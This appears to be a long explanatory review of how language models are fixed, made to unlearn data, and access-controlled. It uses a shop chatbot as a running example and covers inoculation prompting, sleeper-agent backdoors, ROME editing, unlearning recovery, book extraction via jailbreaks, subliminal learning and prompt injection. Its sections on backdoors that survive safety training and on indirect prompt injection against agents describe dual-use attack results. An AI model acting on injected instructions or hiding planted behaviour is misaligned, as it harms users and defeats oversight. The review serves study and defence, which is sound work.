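A version of the third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a fixed instruction to every training example that accounts for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used it on a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when it answers in a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. With it, most of the trained models rarely or never did so, but the persona appeared in nearly all answers when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back in the prompt. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning, which told the model never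 to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. Anthropic adds that effective inoculation prompts may be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens their effect.

Researchers have also tried to limit side effects during fine-tuning itself. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and found a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and staying aligned. Mixing in examples of good behaviour was not enough alone. A simple penalty for departing from the original model's answers on such examples did better than more sophisticated methods. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) does recommend mixing in safety examples, but only ones that an aligned and a misaligned model treat very differently. Which examples a developer chooses may therefore matter more than how many.

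### Behaviour that survives safety training

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the input and then did something harmful. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could persist through standard safety training. One standard method is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them safely. In some cases, this taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They then seemed safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

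Later evidence is less clear. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with two sizes of Meta's Llama model. The researchers trained five models to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a trigger, then tried two repairs. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the three large models, but not from the other two. Training on answers in the style of a pirate stopped it in all three. But the hostile phrase came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Neither repair worked on one of the two small models.

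In some runs the behaviour disappeared early in the repair and returned as the same training continued. The results also depended on details that an outside auditor would rarely know, such as the optimisation algorithm used to train the behaviour into the model. A method of preparing the training data that had made the behaviour more persistent in the original 2024 experiments made it less persistent in the new ones.

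Defenders do have some new tools. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that planted the behaviour, so a defender can extract those examples from the model. Removing the behaviour is more delicate. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that triggers that make a model switch to another language work largely through the same components that the model uses for ordinary language, so simply disabling those components could damage the model's general abilities. All these papers study planted behaviours, and a bad habit that a model picked up by accident might be easier or harder to remove.

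### Editing the weights directly

Direct editing is the closest developers can get to rewriting a faulty line of code. ROME, a well-known method introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues in 2022, begins by locating a fact within the model. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model continues with "Seattle". The researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original internal values one at a time to see which bring "Seattle" back. The most important values tend to be in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

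ROME then uses one matrix of weights in such a layer, W, as its store of keys and values. The key k* represents the Space Needle, and the method searches for a value v* that makes the model name a different city. It then adds this to W:

(v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit works on its target. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to k*ᵀC⁻¹k, the overlap that Hu and colleagues found in every layer they examined. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads edits over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the step that locates the fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, so that step may matter less than it seems.

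A good edit should also change the answers that follow from the new fact. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Rome should also place it in Italy. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Edited models often repeated the new fact but failed to adjust related ones, and stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked better. The shop's edited chatbot might correctly give the return limit as 30 days, then tell a customer on day 45 that she can still return her shoes.

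Damage also builds up over many edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly in 2024, the models lost earlier edits and other abilities gradually at first, then abruptly. AlphaEdit (2025) delays this by restricting each edit to weight changes chosen to leave a sample of other facts unaffected. This protects the model only to the extent that the sample represents what users will ask.

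The newest results are more encouraging. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edited out a planted behaviour instead of a fact. They compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger and found that a single direction, b, accounted for most of the difference. Removing b from the weights stopped the behaviour but also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because b overlapped with the directions involved in refusing.

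A two-number example illustrates the solution from Kim and colleagues. Suppose that part of a layer writes the output w = (1, 1), that the first number drives refusals, and that b = (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of w and b is 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 times b from w brings the inner product to zero, but leaves w = (0.16, −0.12), which removes most of the refusal signal. Their method instead changes w only along the part of b unrelated to refusals, here (0, 0.8). This gives w = (1, −0.75), which also has an inner product of zero with b but keeps the refusal signal intact. However, the second number moves by 1.75 instead of 1.12, so any other behaviour that relies on it, and that nobody thought to protect, will change more.

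In two models with about 4 billion weights, this method cut the planted behaviour's success rate from over 99% to 1.7% in one and 5.0% in the other, averaged over six versions of the attack. General abilities fell by less than 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate above 65% in both models. In one test, removing b without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, and the full method raised it by about 6. The method did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, leaving a success rate of up to 15.5%.

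This is good evidence that a targeted fix to the weights can work. But Kim and colleagues assume the defender already knows the trigger, which makes the task easier, just as a software bug is easier to fix when someone can reproduce it at will.

### Changing the surrounding software

A developer who doesn't want to change the weights can add a classifier, a separate model that reads the input or output and decides whether to block it. Retraining the classifier can't alter what the main model has learned. The classifier can still make the product worse, mainly through false refusals and extra computing costs.

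Sharma and colleagues tested this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block, used a language model to generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the results. Outside testers tried at length to find one jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question, and failed against an early version, but that version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to run. A later version still blocked most jailbreaks and refused only slightly more harmless requests than the unprotected model. It noticeably increased the computing needed per answer, and some participants in a public challenge eventually got past it.

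Classifiers are also quick to update. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and asked how fast a developer could block them afterwards. They took one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and retrained an input filter on these. The retrained filter blocked most further attempts of the same type and, less reliably, altered versions of it. Like an antivirus update, this process can't begin until somebody notices the attack.

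Even a low rate of false refusals blocks many harmless users, because nearly all users are harmless. If the shop's chatbot gets 100,000 honest questions a day and its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it turns away 500 customers a day. If ten attackers also write in and the filter catches them all, 98% of the blocked messages still come from honest people. A bank or a biology service might accept that. The shop would probably do better to put the return limit in the system prompt and let the order system enforce it when a customer asks for a refund.

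### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Developers usually fix many faults at once. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft did this for Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models. Staff collected safety examples, then mixed them with general examples for post-training. They ran safety and quality tests to choose release candidates, which a separate red team then tried to get harmful content out of. Staff used the weaknesses the red team found to guide the next set of training examples, and repeated the cycle. Microsoft says that several rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can.

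Harmful responses to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average. That team's findings had guided the training, so the fall may well have been smaller on unfamiliar attacks. Testers could still get harmful content from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by role-playing over several messages, in all four languages they tried.

The models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones, so a model can refuse most unsafe prompts without refusing a quarter of the safe ones.

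Phi-3's retraining cycle was closer to repeated quality control on a product in development than to patching one in use. It followed the same routine as patching, in which someone reports a fault, the developer attempts a fix, and testers check for regressions. But each round retrained the model on a broad mixture of examples and could change any of its answers, including ones that were already right. Much of the work also took place before release, when no customer yet relied on the old behaviour.

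Each new model needs the full set of tests again because it can improve on some and get worse on others. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives results on the same internal tests for Phi-4, Microsoft's next-generation model, which is about the size of Phi-3-medium. The share of jailbreak tests that produced harmful content fell from 11.1% to 7.3%, and failures to withhold protected material, such as song lyrics, fell from 25.1% to 12.1%. But when the model was prompted to continue a harmful text, the failure rate rose from 1.0% to 3.6%.

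## Experiments on deleting data and knowledge from a model

Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase everything it holds about her. The shop can easily delete her rows from the order system, but it also fine-tuned its chatbot on past support chats, including hers. Her chats slightly changed many of the chatbot's weights, and every later training step built on those changes, so nobody can now tell how much of any weight is due to her. Deleting the chat files keeps the shop from using them again, but it doesn't change the chatbot.

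Researchers call methods for undoing that influence machine unlearning. A strict definition comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Let A be the training procedure, D the data that may stay, d the customer's chats and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if

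U(A(D ∪ d), d) has the same probability distribution as A(D).

The shop ends up with a model that it would have been just as likely to get by training without her chats. Because training involves randomness, nobody can check this by comparing two files of weights.

Approximate unlearning is meant to produce a model close to one retrained without the deleted data. Some methods come with a proof of how close the two are, under assumptions that suit simple models better than chatbots. Most methods for language models train the existing model a little more and test the result. A related technique, differential privacy, limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for deletion, because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything.

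### Retraining one shard at a time

The simplest exact method is to delete the data and train again from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for every customer who asks. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper one, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer has to set it up before the first request arrives:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in exactly one of them.
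2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let the models share nothing during training.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice.
4. In use, give every input to all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. When someone asks for deletion, find the slice that holds her record, go back to the weights saved just before it, and retrain that one model from there without the record.

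Say the shop has 120,000 chats in four shards, each with three slices of 10,000. To train one shard's model, the program processes 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 = 60,000 chats, so training all four models means processing 240,000. Training one ordinary model takes the same work if the program goes through all the chats twice. If the customer's chat is in the last slice of its shard, the shop repeats only the last step, which processes 30,000 chats, an eighth of the full amount. This matches the general formula for the best-case speed-up, (R + 1)S/2 with S shards and R slices. If her chat is in the first slice, the shop repeats all three steps and the speed-up is fourfold. Averaged over the three slices, the shop processes about 46,700 chats, roughly a fifth of what full retraining requires.

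The savings shrink when many people request deletion, because their records lie in different shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, the formula gives a speed-up of up to 510 times for one request. Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each kind of object. Starting every model from one already trained on images cut the loss to about two points, but retraining a shard's model can't remove anything the starting model had learned.

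The shop's chatbot has the same limitation. The shop could shard its own support chats and keep a small separate set of fine-tuned weights for each shard, but that wouldn't help delete text that the developer used in the first large training run. The developer can't apply SISA afterwards to a model it trained in the ordinary way, and few developers would want twenty weaker language models in place of one strong one.

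### Removal and suppression

Because removal takes so many resources, most unlearning methods for language models only try to keep certain content out of the outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, which takes information out of the weights. They argue that policymakers often want a result that neither can guarantee.

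Suppose a developer wants an image model to stop drawing Spiderman. It could delete every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is the most exact form of unlearning. But the data would still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and the model might learn the character from those. An extended version of the paper shows that this has happened with Mickey Mouse. The developers of the image model CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Some were personal photographs in which Mickey appears, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey on request. A more cautious developer could also delete pictures of costumes, comics, and anything red and blue, but the model would then lose a lot that nobody objected to.

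A filter on the outputs would catch many drawings of Spiderman. But it has to recognise him, so somebody must keep the information that the developer wanted to delete.

Personal data raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records. A user who types in the patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about her illness, because the model learned from similar patients. Users can also paste removed material into a prompt, and the model can work with it as before.

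These arguments are about guarantees, and Cooper and colleagues accept that removal can make an unwanted output less likely and that courts may be satisfied with reasonable efforts. Their distinction between removal and suppression is most useful for choosing a method. If the customer objects that the shop used her chats without her consent, only removal addresses the complaint, even if the chatbot could still guess her shoe size. If she is afraid that the chatbot will tell a stranger her address, suppression may be enough for as long as it works.

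*Position* (2026) argues that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for methods that aim to match retraining without a precisely specified set of data. The paper accepts that applying the term to suppression as well is reasonable, since suppression addresses real safety and privacy problems and often doesn't require access to the training data. But a buyer who hears that a model has "unlearned" something can't tell whether the developer tried to match retraining or to suppress something in the model.

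### "Unlearned" facts that come back

Further training can show whether unlearning removed a fact or only hid it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that are nearly impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero (I(U(θ); Y) = 0).

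Nobody can compute whether a large model's weights still contain the facts it was made to unlearn, so researchers tested this indirectly. They made a model unlearn five groups of facts, retrained it on four of them, and asked it about the fifth. They chose the groups so that learning four would teach the model almost nothing about the fifth. If the model could answer questions about the fifth group again, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

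Deeb and Roger mainly used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods. After retraining on 628 questions, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. But a check with invented birthdays supports the main conclusion. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was retrained on four of the five groups and scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, so the retraining taught it very little about that group.

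Another result with the birthdays was more encouraging for the shop. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods worked fairly well, with recovery below 35%. Facts learned in a late, light round of training may be easier to remove than facts learned in the first large run, though this result comes from only one dataset.

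Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found even easier ways to undo unlearning. Rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold, and training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recoveries largely to similar syntax in the harmless text and the forgotten answers. A developer could therefore delete something, test the deletion and report it in good faith, but a customer such as the shop could then reverse it by fine-tuning the model on ordinary chats.

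*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It describes a method that reads answers from a model's internal activity. The method found answers that models were concealing because of a prompt or training to feign ignorance, but not answers targeted by two common unlearning methods, one of which Deeb and Roger had also tested. The paper counts this knowledge as erased because no prompt brings it back, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), by contrast, reports recoverable traces inside models whose outputs showed no sign of the deleted information.

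For governance, who can retrain the model matters more than which of these papers defines "erased" better. People who can only send prompts to a hosted model may never recover the knowledge, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to restore it by retraining the model.

### Books in the weights

Authors and AI companies disagree in court about whether models contain copies of their training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

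p = p(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

They then repeated the calculation every ten characters until the end of the book. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so they treated any passage with p of at least 0.1% as memorised.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*. It would also give the next 50 tokens word for word at least half the time for passages covering 43% of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those who sued Meta. An average rate is therefore nearly useless to an author who wants to know about one book. In a book published after the model's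 training ended, the method found only a standard copyright notice and popular quotations, so lucky guesses can't explain the results.

Unlike those models, hosted products have safeguards against repeating their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025. It recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Extraction required a jailbreak for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. Across eleven copyrighted books, most attempts yielded 10% or less.

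*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that post-training suppresses memorised text without removing it. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it and two other large models on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models could reproduce more than 80% of some books by other authors, with single runs of over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so practice at the task can't be the whole explanation. With Llama 3.1 405B, the original model reproduced a lot of text, the post-trained version reproduced hardly any, and fine-tuning brought most of it back.

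The 80% figure needs care because the measure counts matches as short as five words. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of more than 50, so much of a "reproduced" book may be scattered phrases. But GPT-4o reproduced nearly 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which are too long to be coincidental.

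### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer that deletes a model may still keep text the model wrote and use it to train the next one. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that such text can pass on traits it never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

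In the original experiments, the effect needed a teacher and student built from the same base model. The interference formula suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which gave the teacher its trait. On an unrelated input x, their outputs then differ by about ⟨∇f(x), Δ⟩. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the two outputs changes the student's weights by

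η · ⟨∇f(x), Δ⟩ · ∇f(x).

The inner product of this change with Δ is η · ⟨∇f(x), Δ⟩², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait or leaves it where it was, whatever x is about, at least while the changes are small. If the two models started from different weights, they no longer differ by a small Δ, and the argument fails.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small additional set of weights. As they made this set larger, the effect grew and then faded, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

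Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model even when they trained all its weights. It also passed between models that didn't share starting weights, training data or design, though it was much weaker there. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every comparison student:

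| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is thus very helpful but not necessary. The models were small, most with 160 million weights, and the trait, a fondness for bears, was harmless. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained successive generations of models on each other's outputs and found that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student.

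If a regulator orders a company to destroy a model but lets it keep the model's outputs, a successor trained on them could inherit part of what the order was meant to eliminate. Searching the outputs for forbidden words wouldn't help, since the numbers in these experiments contained no words. A record of which model produced which training data would at least show which successors to check.

### Leaving the knowledge out

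Developers can avoid many of these problems by never teaching the model the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. Their open-weight models withstood much more fine-tuning on such text than models with safeguards added afterwards, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

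Filtering training data can't help a customer who asks for deletion after the model is trained. It also requires someone to decide in advance what to leave out. The extended version of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a person can work out formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and few developers would want a model that knows no chemistry.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a method for removing skills from models that are already trained. In one test, the researchers suppressed the Korean of a model that could use Korean and English, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new model learned what the suppressed model could still do and little of the suppressed skill. It relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the suppressed model did, and came closer to a model trained on filtered data.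 Starting from random weights is essential because a copy of the old model would still have Korean in its weights. Even so, Tang and colleagues' results suggest that faint traces might pass to the new model. The method also takes a lot of compute, since in these tests the new model took as many training steps as the original.

Methods that need less compute are improving too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets minor components of a model's internal activity. After a test like Deeb and Roger's, its models scored much lower on questions about cyberattacks than models treated with earlier methods. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower relearning than with older methods, but its models still did not match a retrained one.

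### What a test can certify

When a model recites a long passage and controls rule out guessing, the passage must be in its weights. Failing to extract the passage is much weaker evidence that it is gone. Suppose a tester sends the shop's chatbot 3,000 typical questions, and no answer reveals the customer's address. The tester can then be 95% confident that the chatbot leaks the address in fewer than about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of answers to such questions. At 100,000 questions a day, that still allows up to about 100 leaks a day. The test also doesn't show how the chatbot would answer unusual questions, or what it would reveal after more fine-tuning.

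For this reason, the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) limits any claim of removal to the access routes, conditions and times tested. Deeb and Roger describe a similar limit of their own test. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, and the model would pass the test even though all the facts were still in its weights.

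A stricter test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives both models the same further training and measures how much each recovers. If the unlearned model recovers more, some of the deleted information probably survived. The paper tests models trained on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. These models take much less computation to retrain than a language model. A developer with the resources to retrain a large language model for comparison would probably just release the retrained one.

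*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tries to certify unlearning without access to a retrained model. Its first pass mark was so poorly calibrated that even retrained models failed in most cases. After recalibration, the procedure issued a certificate in a third of cases and reached no decision in the rest. A deliberate attempt to pass by suppression alone succeeded in a quarter of cases. The paper concludes that a certificate means little unless the procedure can also return "uncertified".

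With SISA, the evidence comes from the training procedure instead of the model's answers. An auditor can check which shard held the customer's chats, which saved weights the shop went back to, and which data it retrained on. If the records are accurate, her chats have no influence on the retrained weights. But the shop has to find every copy first, because a duplicate of her chat in another shard would still influence the model.

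## Security tests of access control in and around a model

If nobody can reliably delete a customer's address from the chatbot's weights, the shop could try to control who sees it instead. Access control covers three questions: who may hold or query the weights, what a given user may learn from them, and what the model may do on a user's behalf. The shop's order system handles all three by checking the user's account before it acts. For a model, the same check works well for guarding the weights and, with some effort, for limiting actions, but it does little to protect sensitive records once the model has been trained on them.

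### Who may hold or query the weights

The weights are a file, and a company can guard it like any other valuable file by encrypting it, keeping few copies, limiting which accounts can open it and logging every read. The know-how behind AI models is harder to guard because it sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in one short conversation. RAND, a US research organisation, covers this know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) and writes that weights, by contrast, "can be centralized and secured".

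Account checks also carry over to hosted models, because they run before the prompt reaches the model. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A Fable user can't gain access to Mythos by rewording a prompt, because the account check doesn't use the prompt. Fable's safeguards are a less certain barrier, because they have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

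Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's account checks, filters and logs, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND warned that an attacker who obtained the weights would gain "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A company that loses a password file can reset the passwords, but it can't make stolen weights stop working. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can use them in the same ways, and the developer can't take them back. The main protection left is then whatever the developer kept out of the training data.

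### What a user may learn from the weights

Suppose the shop has 40 employees and fine-tunes a staff assistant on its handbook and payroll records. Everyone may read the handbook. In the payroll database, each employee may read only their own row, except the two payroll clerks, who may read every row. If a cashier called Priya asks the database for everyone's salary, she gets only her own row.

Fine-tuning mixed all 40 rows into the same weights, as it did with the customers' chats. The assistant computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ; θ) for its next token, which has no term for the person asking. The shop can put "this user is a cashier" in the prompt, but that only adds words to x₁…xₜ, and Priya can add words there too. The shop also can't attach a permission to the weights that store the manager's salary, because the model uses those weights for other things.

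This suggests that a model is safe only for people who may read every record it was trained on. Here only the two clerks may read them all, so 38 of the shop's 40 employees shouldn't use its handbook assistant. The rule is cautious, since the assistant may never reproduce most of the rows, but the shop can't tell in advance which ones it will reproduce. Lai and Spring made much the same concession for CISA in 2023.

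Researchers have tried to train models to respect roles instead. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether fine-tuned models can answer according to a user's position, including when users try jailbreaks or the stated role doesn't match. Detailed policies seem to be the main difficulty. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted, and warns that a model may appear to respect boundaries until it is used on real data. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity for the same question falls into separate regions under different permission classes, and uses this to control answers without further training.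 Even if this method works well, it only suppresses the salaries, which remain in the weights.

The shop could also train a separate small set of weights, called an adapter, for each permission class, and have ordinary code load the one that matches the user's account. This is a sound design for two classes. But each user, including Priya, is also allowed to read their own row, so each needs a separate adapter. *Permit* (2026) notes that methods that tie explicit rules to data, roles or parts of a model are hard to scale to such fine-grained permissions.

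Retrieval avoids the problem by leaving payroll out of training. When Priya asks a question, a program searches the handbook and the payroll database with her account's permissions and puts what it finds into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from that text. The manager's salary can't appear in the answer except as a guess, however she words the question, because the search never returned it. If the shop changes her permissions or deletes a row, the next search reflects the change.

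*Permit* describes this kind of filtering as common in retrieval systems, along with redacting sensitive fields from the final answer. Redaction is weaker because the model has already read the salary by then, and a filter that looks for "£41,000" may miss "about twice what you earn". The search also has to run under Priya's account. If the shop gives the assistant one account that can read everything and relies on the system prompt to keep salaries private, it loses the row permissions again.

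### Instructions and data in one stream

Permission-checked retrieval controls what Priya may read, but an agent also reads text written by strangers. Suppose the shop's support agent can read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. The surrounding software joins the system prompt, an employee's request and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens. Special markers may show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. Prompt injection works because the model may act on a sentence in the email that is worded as an instruction.

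Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which has affected websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type SQL and the database may run it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command first and then insert the visitor's text only as a value, so the database never runs it as a command.

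In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues against treating the two attacks as equivalent. A database treats commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour their instructions or mark which text is data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. Prompt injection may therefore never get a complete fix like the parameterised query, which also makes it unclear what a bug bounty for reporting a prompt injection would pay for.

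David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He says developers should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, then restrict the tools with ordinary code. He favours a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, a shop's agent would then have no more power over the shop's orders than the stranger does. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that job.

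Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC also called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls in August. In May, cyber security agencies from five countries issued guidance that recommends restricting agents' access to key data, according to ASIS International.

The NCSC's argument shows that nothing guarantees that a boundary inside the model will hold, but not how often attackers get past it. Developers might still train models to resist nearly every attempt.

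### Tests of defences that rely on the model

Early defences seemed effective until attackers adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated attack that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also made 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

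*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even attacks on Opus succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Participants also spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios.

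If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 over repeated attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder gives Anthropic's figures for the later Opus 5. The tests differ, so the rows below don't show a trend.

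| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding agent | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
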